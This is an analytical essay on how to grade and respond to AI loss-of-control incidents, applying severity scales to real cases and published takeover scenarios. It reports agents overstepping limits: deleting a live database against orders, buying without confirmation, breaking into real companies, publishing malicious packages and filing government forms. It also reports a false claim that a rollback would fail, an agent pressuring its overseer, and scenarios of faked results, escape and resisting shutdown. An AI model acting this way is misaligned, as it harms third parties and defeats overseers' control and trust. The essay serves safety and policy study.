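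### Reporting rules in preparation

The federal guidance is voluntary, but the White House has also demanded reports. Hoefer says its new Super Intelligence Force declared in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the reporting process. It is also interested in breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's safeguards), many of which would not be control incidents. "Immediately" is a stricter deadline than any in California or Europe, but the demand sets no minimum level of seriousness, so developers must report a harmless lapse as quickly as a blackout.

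A separate federal rule would require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. In November, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still awaiting White House review. The rule would only partly fill the gap. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital might have to report the intrusion, but the rule is not designed to make the agent's developer explain why the agent did it.

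Under SB 53, California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standard instead, and failing to meet it would violate California law. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on developers who choose to follow it.

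Hoefer also points out that candid reports may be valuable to plaintiffs and prosecutors trying to establish what a company knew and when. SB 53 partly addresses this by exempting incident reports from the state's public records law. From 2027, the emergency office must publish anonymised annual summaries. A report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether the developer was using the model internally. It need not include a measure of severity, so the summaries may count incidents without showing how serious they were.

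California is already considering changes. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, issued in September 2026, cites agents that worked, sometimes together, to defeat AI companies' security protocols. Such behaviour can occur without injuring anyone, and SB 53 might then require a developer to report it only if it met the conditions for deception. The law's annual review won't necessarily fix this, because it covers the definitions of frontier models and developers but not the definition of a critical safety incident.

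In November California published recommendations from its Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts and the emergency office. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recommendations include wider incident reporting and compulsory plans for shutting models down. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

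These are proposals, and the governor's summary does not define an emergency. SB 53's existing test would be a poor definition because officials could not order a shutdown until there had been an injury or $1 billion in losses, and a shutdown could do the most good before then.

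## Grading real incidents of 2025 and 2026

Users and developers have described four recent failures in enough detail to test the scales on them: a deleted database, an unwanted grocery order, break-ins at real companies, and visa applications that nobody had asked for. Customers noticed the first two quickly. The other two happened during Anthropic's tests, and the company took weeks or months to find out.

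### A deleted database and a dozen eggs

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent. According to the running account he posted online, the agent had orders to change nothing without permission. It deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. Lemkin found the data missing and questioned the agent, which replied that a rollback (restoring an earlier saved version) would not work. Lemkin tried one, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to keep development databases separate from live ones.

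The lasting harm seems to have been small, mostly Lemkin's lost time. If the rollback had failed, the records might have been gone for good, but the case would have stayed in the same grade because one app's records could not plausibly be worth close to Apollo's threshold of $1.4 billion.

The other case from 2025 was smaller still. In February, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a web browser, to find cheap eggs for delivery. Operator ordered a dozen and charged Fowler's card $31.43, including delivery. OpenAI had designed it to ask for confirmation before buying anything, and acknowledged afterwards that this safeguard had failed. Fowler noticed the order too late to stop it. The harm was at most the $31.43 charge, and a shop can refund a purchase like this.

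### Claude in real companies' systems

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a fictional company's computers and retrieving hidden information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were told that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but were given no limits on where they could search. The test machines were in fact connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

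Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside computers installed it. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic said it believed all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages in isolated environments to check them. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the firm's live database. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. The model was preparing another when its session ran out of time.

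Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. In four runs, it took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic described in July as the most serious impact it had found. The model recognised in its written reasoning in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. According to the September assessment, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

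An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later identified the target as real and stopped by itself. In the last incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

Anthropic found all of this by reading old transcripts. It began a review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, and halted all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The first two affected organisations it reached had noticed nothing. The review missed the January incident, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that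 looked most relevant, and found no other case as severe.

It is less clear whether anyone had seen warning signs earlier. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual network traffic before July 23. The office wrote that Anthropic's reply to an earlier letter had not addressed this question.

Some of the harm is permanent because nobody can undo the copying of private data. The companies can replace stolen credentials, and they can restore deleted records if they kept backups.

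### Whether the models acted without instructions

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed between July and September, which affects their grading. In July, Anthropic considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told to attack something and apparently mistook the real internet for part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning about whether the targets were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

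The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed the results the model had received during the incident, one at a time, to separate copies of it. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence after only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also reran the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. When Anthropic added evidence that the network was real, the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%. The model took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns with or without this evidence. When Anthropic added an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, the model stopped using its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated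 way to upload the package instead.

These experiments weaken the excuse that Mythos 5 was following instructions under a false belief, because its behaviour hardly depended on the belief. The excuse fits the research model better, because that model spent a lot of time testing whether the internet was real and stopped once it concluded that it was real. But stopping may have been luck, since it carried on with the attack in most of Anthropic's reruns.

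### Similar incidents elsewhere

The OpenAI models that got into Hugging Face left their test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, whereas the Claude models used a connection that was already open. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in August 2026 (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

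Another incident involved Mythos 5 at the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. An agent reportedly tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing it. An earlier letter from Rep. Casar's office calls this the most egregious case in those tests. It is a clearer example of manipulation than anything in the four incidents Anthropic disclosed, because the agent pressured a real person.

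### Twenty visa applications

In another of Anthropic's tests, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. According to Hoefer, the practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed one incomplete visa application in May 2026 and 19 more in August. Nobody processed any of them, and the department said the filings had not compromised its systems.

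Published accounts differ on how the filings came to light. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic found them in an internal review and notified officials in early October. Pace's *Anthropic, sistemi IA hanno compiuto azioni "non intenzionali" su siti governativi* (2026), summarising The Washington Post, says the cases emerged after the State Department gave the number of applications. Both can be true if Anthropic found the filings privately and the department then made them public.

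*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, while EconoTimes describes a partial restriction. Either would prevent a repeat in those tests, but each application had already been submitted. An agency can discard an incomplete form, so little about this case seems irreversible.

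Anthropic disclosed the applications along with several other unintended actions. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that models also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and got round limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic disclosed the false tip to the Philadelphia police about a homicide at the same time. The tip could easily have done more harm than the visa forms if detectives had acted on it.

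### The four cases on the four scales

The gradings in the table are the author's, except where an entry names a source. The warning levels describe the whole field of AI, so the warning-level column shows the level each incident would justify by itself.

| Case | Apollo's grades | Gruetzemacher's classes | Warning levels | US agencies' definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database, 2025 | Deviation, according to Stix and colleagues: limited harm, easily stopped | Class 0: restoring one database was enough | At least Level 3: one system showed three indicators. Level 4 cannot be decided, because its conditions are ambiguous | Probably a control incident: the agent broke an explicit order to change nothing |
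| Operator purchase, 2025 | Deviation, according to Stix and colleagues: a minor, unwanted expense | Class 0: the user could simply stop using the agent | Level 2, if spending money without consent counts as acquiring resources: an isolated incident in production | Probably not a control incident: the agent skipped a confirmation, but a $31 order is hardly "significant" |
| Anthropic's four test incidents, 2026 | Deviation: the known harm is far below $1.4 billion, and halting the tests was easy | Class 0: one company halted its own tests | Cannot be decided: Level 2 if they count as research findings, Level 3 if they count as production incidents | Control incident: the models attacked organisations that nobody had told them to attack |
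| Visa applications, 2026 | Deviation: nobody processed the forms | Class 0: restricting web access in tests was enough | Cannot be decided: it is unclear which indicator they fit, and whether a test on a live site counts as production | Probably a control incident: the model left a practice environment for a live government site. Hoefer takes a similar view |

All four cases get the lowest grade on Apollo's scale and the lowest class, Class 0, on Gruetzemacher's. Class 0 may overstate their severity, because regaining control took little effort. The Sub-LOC category fits them best.

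Gruetzemacher's division between adversarial and accidental cases is harder to apply. Anthropic found no sign that the models in its four incidents tried to evade oversight or had goals beyond the assigned task, which suggests that the incidents were accidental. But its analysis of Mythos 5's internal activity weakly suggested that what the model wrote did not always match its internal state. When Anthropic told the model that its answer would be a private note, the share of answers that acknowledged possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. This is not evidence of a hostile plan, but it makes the model's own account less reliable.

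The warning levels give the strangest result, because the deleted database, which its owner restored, justifies at least Level 3, while break-ins at several real companies might justify only Level 2. The difference depends on whether the setting counts as research or production. From Anthropic's point of view, its incidents happened during research, but the security firm whose database Mythos 5 entered was running a live business. It would be more sensible to classify the incidents by the systems the models reached, which would put them at Level 3 as production incidents.

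Only the US definitions separate the egg order from the break-ins, and the entry for the break-ins is open to some dispute. Opus 4.7 was told to attack a company with a particular name and attacked a company with that name, so one could argue that it followed its instructions. However, the operator had clearly meant to keep the exercise inside a simulation, and under the agencies' guidance neither an unwritten rule nor a configuration mistake excuses the agent. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often, so the missing instructions explain some of its behaviour.

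### How companies and officials rated the incidents

No government agency appears to have formally graded any of the four cases, but several organisations have judged them less formally. Anthropic calls its four test incidents serious, and more severe than any behaviour it had reported in its system cards. It also says they are not a new kind of misalignment, because each involved a single copy of a model working on its assigned task. Anthropic considers the visa forms and the other actions disclosed with them "significantly less severe" in terms of both alignment and security, and says their real-world impact was minimal.

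PBS reported that OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "significant security incident". According to a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office, OpenAI quarantined the model at the centre of the incident and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards.

A company that rates its own failures has an interest in the result, although Anthropic's second assessment was harsher than its first. METR may provide a more independent view. Anthropic has agreed to give it wide access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks.

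The White House reacted most visibly to the case that had done almost no harm. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report that the administration took a more active stance after Anthropic disclosed the incidents involving government systems. This may be partly because the White House had only just set up its task force, but officials also tend to pay more attention when their own websites are affected. None of the scales depends on whose systems an AI agent enters. There are decent reasons to leave that out of a measure of severity; for example, a small company may be much less able to cope with an intrusion than the State Department.

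### The egg order and the break-ins

Apollo's formula gives the $31.43 egg purchase a score of 10 out of 100. If the Claude break-ins cost the affected organisations $10 million in total, which is probably too high an estimate, they would score 47. They would have to cost 140 times as much to reach the grade boundary at 62. The formula therefore ranks the break-ins well above the egg purchase, but a law or emergency plan that used only the grade names would treat both as the same kind of event.

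There is a good argument for using a harm threshold. Criminals break into companies every day, often taking far more than a few hundred rows of data, and nobody treats each case as a national emergency. Calling the Claude incidents a loss of control over AI could be the kind of false alarm that Stix and colleagues warn about. Outsiders can also check a harm threshold against bills and records. A behaviour test requires them to interpret what the operator wanted and what the model was told, and Anthropic itself took six weeks to revise its interpretation.

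The main argument against Apollo's grade is that the harm depended heavily on luck. Anybody could have installed the package that Mythos 5 published. The 15 computers that installed it seem to have belonged to security firms that expect malicious software, but a hospital or a bank might have done so instead. The grade would depend on who happened to download a file in a particular hour, even though the model would have done the same thing in either case.

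The behaviour could also recur. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise and found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models acted only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so the 30% figure may overstate how often they would do this to a real company. Still, the risk of recurrence gives Anthropic a reason to keep working on the problem, even though the harm from the original incidents does not.

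However, the behaviour test separates the egg order from the break-ins only because the agencies' definition includes the word "significant". If the word refers to the amount of harm, the definition contains a harm threshold without a number. If it refers to the safeguard that the agent broke, the egg order arguably qualifies, because confirming purchases was the main way Operator's user controlled spending. An agent that skips confirmation for a $31 purchase might also skip it for a $31,000 one, which most people would call significant.

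The behaviour test also groups events that most people would want to separate. The visa forms and the break-ins are probably both control incidents, although the forms led to some discarded paperwork and the break-ins to stolen data. Anthropic's models also used link-shortening services to get round the limits on a tool for fetching web pages. If those limits were meant to restrict what the models could do, this might count too, depending again on how "significant" is interpreted.

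A harm scale could be more sensitive to small events than Apollo's scale. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* rates incidents on 13 kinds of harm, including financial loss and property damage, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. A grader could use it to place the break-ins above the visa forms without claiming that either was a national event. One weakness is that a language model assigns the ratings from voluntarily submitted reports. Another is that the taxonomy can't distinguish a model that stops when it realises its target is real from one that carries on, if both do the same damage.

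For incidents this small, the behaviour test is more useful than the harm threshold. The harm threshold gives every known case the same grade, which can reassure the public but doesn't help engineers decide which failure to investigate first. It will become more useful if an AI system ever causes losses as large as those the threshold was designed to grade.

### Easy to stop, but slow to notice

A deviation must be easy to stop, and all four cases count as easy to stop once somebody knows about them. Lemkin and Fowler noticed because they were affected. In the January incident, the model broke into outside systems about seven months before Anthropic found out. Each of the seven runs in the four test incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and those whose endings are known ended because the model stopped or the session finished. If the agents had kept running, the delay in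 noticing them could have mattered a great deal.

Telling a model to stop may also be less reliable than it sounds. Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when three more of its own steps followed the reminder. Cutting the network connection would have worked every time, but only if someone had been watching.

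Anthropic has since tested whether its monitoring would catch the same behaviour. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught it. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because, based on that reasoning, it classified the environment as simulated. A similar incident would therefore be fairly easy to stop on systems with live monitoring but could go unnoticed for months elsewhere. Apollo's cost-based measure of persistence would not reflect this difference.

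## Whether the grades follow one another as phases

Some scenarios pass through Apollo Research's three grades roughly in order: an AI system first misbehaves in small ways, then causes great damage that people manage to contain, and finally escapes human control for good. Others reach the highest grade without passing through the lower ones, and in some, people lose control slowly without any incident that a grader would record.

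A grade describes how bad an outcome is, whereas a phase describes where events stand in time. A person who touches molten metal can get a third-degree burn without first having a first-degree burn. An infection, by contrast, has an incubation period before symptoms appear, whether the case is mild or severe. The steps that Gruetzemacher lists for managing an incident (detection, verification, response and recovery) are phases, because they come in that order however severe the incident is.

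Stix and colleagues think a scenario could cascade from one grade to another, but they do not claim that their grades are phases. They leave open which sequences of events are likely to lead to loss of control.

Their definitions also make the grades awkward to use as phases. Whether a loss is bounded or strict depends on whether people can eventually contain it, which may be impossible to know at the time. In Critch and Russell's story about a runaway automated economy, the loss is bounded in the best ending and strict in the worst. Someone grading the loss before people had tried to shut the economy down could not tell which grade applied.

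### Three possible courses

In Kalra and Boudreaux's story about the electricity grid, the situation worsens step by step. AI systems cause blackouts to balance supply and demand, and the blackouts become longer and more frequent. Consumers buy batteries, which increases demand further. The AI systems respond by taking control of power plants and restricting battery production, and by 2028 some of them block human intervention entirely. Officials who kept track of the blackouts would have had some warning.

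*AI 2027* ends with an AI system killing most people with biological weapons it has already spread. This scenario jumps directly to the highest grade. Measured by deaths, it goes from zero to near-extinction within hours.

A sudden jump in harm can still follow long preparation. Another of the scenarios that Stix and colleagues collected, by Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen, begins with an AI system that takes over the data centre where its developers are training it. It fakes its performance results to avoid suspicion, finds security flaws, escapes, and copies itself to data centres around the world. It then helps terrorist groups make biological weapons, which they release everywhere at once. The public sees no harm until the release, so the scenario is a direct jump on a scale that measures harm. But the system has been getting harder to stop all along, so a scale that measures this would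 show step-by-step worsening.

People can also lose control without any noticeable deviation. They might hand more and more decisions to AI systems that mostly do what they are told, until people can no longer take those decisions back. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks and maps the steps from hazard to harm for each. Separating them is sensible because the same sequence is unlikely to fit both a takeover lasting hours and decades of growing dependence.

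### CyberChain Reaction, stage by stage

Apollo's $13.3 trillion estimate for a security AI that locks administrators out is based on Kalra and Boudreaux's story *CyberChain Reaction*. Stix and colleagues grade the whole story as bounded. The table instead applies Apollo's grades to each stage, once by the harm done so far and once by how hard the system would be to stop. The version Stix and colleagues quote gives only two dates, 2027 and 2028, so the later stages are in order but undated.

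| When | What happens | Grade by realised harm | Grade by difficulty of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | Organisations adopt the system quickly, and security incidents fall sharply | None | Deviation at most: each organisation could probably switch back |
| By 2027 | Many sectors depend on the system | None | Probably bounded: removing it would mean replacing the defences of every sector |
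| 2028 | The system pursues "perfect security", floods staff with alerts and starts acting on its own | Deviation | Bounded |
| Next | It treats human delays as a risk and locks administrators out, which disrupts government, banking, healthcare and transport | Deviation at first, then bounded within days | Bounded |
| Next | It treats shutdown attempts as threats, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl | Bounded | Bounded |
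| Next | People take systems offline, but the AI system survives in backups and firmware (software built into hardware) and resists removal | Bounded | Bounded |
| End | Recovery is slow, and the United States turns to foreign aid | Bounded | Falling, if people are removing what is left of the system |

A grader who looked only at harm would see 2027 as a success, since the system had prevented many attacks. The 2027 grade for difficulty of stopping is the least certain entry in the table, because the story gives no details about how hard the system would have been to remove. If removal would still have been easy, this grade would rise in 2028, when the system locks administrators out, still slightly before the harm became large.

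Once the disruption begins, the harm grade would rise quickly. Stix and colleagues put annual US output at $29.18 trillion, or about $80 billion a day. A disruption that cut output by 1% would pass the $1.4 billion boundary in less than two days, but the administrators would already have lost their access by then.

The two grades also differ at the end of an incident. Realised harm is a running total that can never fall, so by this measure the incident would still count as a bounded loss years after people had removed the last copy of the system. The difficulty of stopping the system falls as people remove it, so only this second measure could show that the incident was ending.

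In the grid story, the harm grade might well rise first, because people endure long blackouts before any of the AI systems blocks human intervention entirely.

### How late a harm-based grade can be

Waiting for harm to reach a threshold before assigning a grade could lose weeks. Suppose an AI system has caused $1 million of damage when somebody starts counting, and the total doubles every week. It reaches $16 million after four weeks, $1.02 billion after ten and $2.05 billion after eleven, passing Apollo's lower boundary about halfway through week 11.

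Suppose also that containment stops being easy halfway through week 4, perhaps because copies of the system have spread beyond the developer's machines. The damage at that point is about $11.3 million, less than 1% of the boundary between deviation and bounded loss. The grade changes to bounded loss about seven weeks later.

The general formula for the delay is:

delay = doubling time × log2(boundary / harm when cheap containment ends)

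Here log2 is the number of doublings from the smaller figure to the larger one, which is 6.95. If the damage doubled every day, the grade would change about seven days late. Even with a boundary of $100 million, which is 14 times lower, the grade would change about three weeks late.

The example assumes that damage grows at a constant rate, that people can count it immediately, and that cheap containment ends at a definite moment. Real incidents are unlikely to fit these assumptions. If the count ran two weeks behind, the grade would change about nine weeks late. The delay also depends on the system becoming hard to stop while the damage is still small. If containment became expensive only when the damage reached $1 billion, the grade would be just three or four days late.

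Between week 4 and week 11, the incident fits none of Apollo's verbal definitions. It is too hard to stop to count as a deviation, but it has not caused the great damage that a bounded loss requires. Under the formula, however, it would be a deviation throughout.

Apollo's score would be more useful than its grades during those weeks. A loss of $1 million scores 41 and each doubling adds 2 points, so anyone who plotted the score weekly would see it rise in a straight line towards the boundary at 62 and could predict the crossing well in advance. This would not work for a direct jump, because there would be no early damage to plot.

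The Institute for Security and Technology borrows Ernest Hemingway's line about bankruptcy to describe how people might lose control: "Gradually, and then suddenly." Damage that kept doubling would look like this to anyone watching a fixed boundary. More than 99% of the damage done by the end of week 11 would have happened after week 4, even though the growth rate never changed.

### Suspended loss of control

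Apollo's report describes a sequence of events, but its steps are not the three grades. The sequence begins with what Stix and colleagues call a state of vulnerability. In this state, an AI system has the capabilities, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong, or could get them without further help. People might create this state by giving a system too much authority, or the system might create it by bypassing its limits.

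A catalyst then has to turn vulnerability into loss. Stix and colleagues compare this to igniting a bomb whose parts are already in place. The catalyst could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", an error that does not come from the system having the wrong goals. They give a harmless example of a pure malfunction: early GPT models explained the word "distribute" when users asked what the string "SolidGoldMagicarp" referred to.

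Stix and colleagues call a loss of control suspended if it is going to happen but has not happened yet. An AI system might be accumulating resources without having harmed anyone, or safeguards might be holding it back temporarily. People may not know that a loss is suspended, or why. The imaginary agent that lies dormant in a dozen countries is an example, provided it would eventually do great harm.

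Stix and colleagues define a suspended loss as one that will happen at some future point, yet they advise society to keep it suspended forever. A loss that people prevent forever never happens, so by this definition it was never suspended. A clearer definition would call a loss suspended when the conditions for it are present and it *may* follow.

The term also covers two situations that differ in urgency. The danger grows every day if a system is accumulating resources, but it may stay the same if safeguards are holding the system back and nothing changes.

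Stix and colleagues reply, in effect, that a system's capabilities, permissions and surroundings always shift while it is in use. They conclude that every deployment is "a roll of the dice" unless people can rule out a catalyst. If each deployment carried an independent 0.1% risk, the chance of at least one loss in 1,000 deployments would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. This assumes the risk stays the same. If safeguards improved so quickly that each deployment was half as risky as the one before, the combined risk would never exceed 0.2%, however many deployments there were. Safeguards are unlikely to improve that quickly, but the risk need not stay constant either. The argument is a good reason to keep improving safeguards, but it is weaker as proof that people will eventually lose control.

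### Warnings and early phases

Stix and colleagues suggest that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for much worse events. They leave open which deviations are warnings, how much researchers can infer from them, and what action to take in response. They also note that people may lose control so gradually that they might already be on course for a serious loss without any visible damage.

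A deviation can be a warning without being an early phase of a larger incident. In the doubling example, the small incident and the large one are the same event at different times. But when Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database, the incident ended once Lemkin had restored the data, and it cannot grow into a disaster. It may still reveal a weakness, since an agent that ignores an explicit order in one company could ignore one somewhere more dangerous.

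Researchers would ideally compare the deviations that came before severe losses with those that led to nothing, but no severe loss has happened yet. For now, they have to ask whether the same behaviour would have been much more harmful in a system with more access, and whether it made the system harder to stop. On the question of access, the Mythos 5 break-in is probably a more important warning than the unwanted eggs, because the model carried on despite strong evidence that its targets were real.

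### Slow loss of control

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system attempting a sudden takeover. These institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, consumers, voters and soldiers. As AI systems take over more of these roles, the institutions have less reason to look after human interests. For example, a government that got most of its taxes from automated companies might worry less about keeping its citizens content. Those citizens could also find it harder to change the government's policies, since they would have less economic power.

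This process may involve no incident to grade. Each company that replaces its staff with AI systems may get exactly what it wanted, and the economy may grow every year. The first clear sign of trouble could be a failed attempt to reverse course.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025) distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. A decisive risk involves an abrupt catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. With accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. The same event might do little damage to a healthy society.

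Grading events one at a time is particularly misleading when harm accumulates. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 separate incidents that cost $100 million each. Each is a deviation by Apollo's formula, but together they cost $100 billion, about 71 times the boundary. Even this total leaves out how one disruption can make the next worse, for instance by exhausting the people who deal with emergencies.

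*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, uses "hot mess" to describe an accumulation of problems in which many factors combine and nobody can point to a single event or cause. Its author guesses that a bad outcome from artificial general intelligence would probably fall into this category. The guess is only indirect evidence about loss of control, because the category covers many kinds of failure.

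Stix and colleagues included the papers by Kulveit and Kasirzadeh in their review of 130 works, but none of the 12 scenarios on their graph came from either paper. Each scenario needed an outcome concrete enough to price, which is probably why the resulting grades suit identifiable events better than slow decline.

### Conditions instead of stages

*Misalignment, incorrigibility, and empowerment* (2026), by Jess Whittlestone and Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, instead defines loss of control by the conditions that make it possible. According to Gruetzemacher, the paper proposes a new definition and a way of modelling threats, with misalignment, corrigibility and empowerment as its components. A corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off, so the danger comes from incorrigibility. Empowerment here means that a system has the power to affect the world.

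These three conditions can arise in any of six orders, so they do not form a fixed sequence of phases. In *CyberChain Reaction*, the security system has power by 2027, shows its misalignment in 2028 when it pursues security at everyone's expense, and becomes clearly incorrigible when it treats shutdown attempts as threats. In Barnett and Gillen's story, the system appears misaligned from the start, then avoids correction by faking its results, and gains most of its power after it escapes.

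The three conditions can still indicate how close a situation is to loss of control. If all three are necessary, a system that meets two of them is one condition away, even if it has never harmed anyone. People could also move it further away, for example by revoking its permissions. But each condition is a matter of degree. Most AI agents have some power and occasionally do things their users did not intend, so somebody has to decide how much of each is enough.

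*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides the risk in a similar way, drawing on theories of how people come to commit crimes. Its three factors are a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. It breaks these into 13 aspects that researchers can measure separately. The misaligned motives include self-preservation, power-seeking and sycophancy, which means seeking approval at the expense of the truth.

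Adding evasion of monitoring as a factor is useful because it helps people following events over time judge how much weight to give a period without known incidents. Neither set of conditions fits gradual disempowerment very well, though. People could come to depend on thousands of AI systems, each of which would obey an order to shut down, and find that giving the order would do too much harm.

### Which scales can serve as timelines

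Apollo's grades cannot serve as a timeline, because whether a loss is bounded or strict depends on how events end, and a grade based on total harm never goes back down. The grades are better suited to comparing scenarios or classifying past incidents.

Gruetzemacher's division between extremely costly and impossible recovery has a similar problem, because it depends on whether any future attempt to regain control could succeed. Entrenchment, one of the axes for sorting scenarios, works better as a timeline when an AI system has escaped, because the system may start on a few identifiable machines and become harder to remove as it spreads. Responders could track this spread even if the system had done no harm.

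The warning levels from Tkeshelashvili and colleagues look the most like a timeline because they rise from no evidence to an emergency. Researchers could use them to date changes in what people know about the whole field, such as the month when incidents outside the laboratory became common. The levels cannot show how far a particular incident has progressed, and a single fast incident could take the field from a low level to the highest.

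The US agencies did not design their categories as a sequence, but some incidents move through them in order, from near-miss to control incident to serious damage. Other incidents skip the near-miss, as when an agent gets out of a test network on its first attempt, or stop before serious damage, as when an agent gets out but doesn't touch anything.

For a single incident, a list of dates would be more informative than any of these scales. It could record when the system first exceeded its limits, when somebody noticed, when the system stopped being easy to contain, when the harm began and when people regained control. These events would not always happen in the same order. Anthropic noticed the January 2026 break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 months after the run had ended. Slow loss of control has no obvious first date, so organisations would have to check for it regularly, for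 example by testing whether a hospital or a power company can still operate for a day without its AI systems.

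## Using a grade to decide the response to an incident

Responders have to act before they know most of the facts that a grade depends on. In the first hours, they may not know how many copies of an AI system are running, whether it is working against them or what it could do next. A rough grade can still help them decide quickly who takes charge. It helps much less in deciding whether to shut something down, because that decision depends mainly on harm that has not happened yet.

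### What RAND found about detection and escalation

RAND's 2025 study of emergency preparedness found that, even before there is an incident to grade, governments and companies lack a common framework for analysing loss of control and disagree about which AI capabilities could lead to it and which warning signs are best. They rely on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, with little checking by independent evaluators. Late detection also limits the response, because containment may fail once a system has gained control of significant resources.

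RAND wants developers to write clear escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly. It suggests governments consider compulsory reporting and protect whistleblowers. It also calls for better coordination between developers, AI safety institutes and government departments, but its main recommendations don't name one organisation to take charge or link specific actions to levels of severity.

According to Gruetzemacher, a second RAND paper from 2025, by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, argues that planning a response is urgent and gives an initial outline, focused on the institutions and governance it would need. Gruetzemacher describes the 2026 framework as the first to map classes of loss-of-control incident to proportional responses, which suggests that neither RAND study had done so.

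### The nuclear scale

Nuclear officials have used the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) to rate the severity of events since 1990. Its seven levels are anomaly, incident, serious incident, accident with local consequences, accident with wider consequences, serious accident and major accident. Events with no safety significance are rated below the scale, at Level 0. In *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) says each level should be about ten times as severe as the one below. A single death from radiation is Level 4, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island is Level 5 and the Chernobyl disaster is Level 7.

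Officials rate each event on harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers that hold radioactive material in, and failures of safety measures, then use the highest of the three ratings. If only safety measures fail, the event cannot go above Level 3, however close it came to disaster. If a reactor's fuel melts, the event can reach Level 5 even when the radioactive material stays inside the containment building.

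Officials grade large nuclear accidents by how much radioactive material escaped instead of the doses people received, because a prompt evacuation can keep doses low even after a serious accident. A scale for AI incidents that counts only the harm that occurred has the same problem as grading by dose, because an incident would be recorded as trivial if responders stopped a dangerous system just in time.

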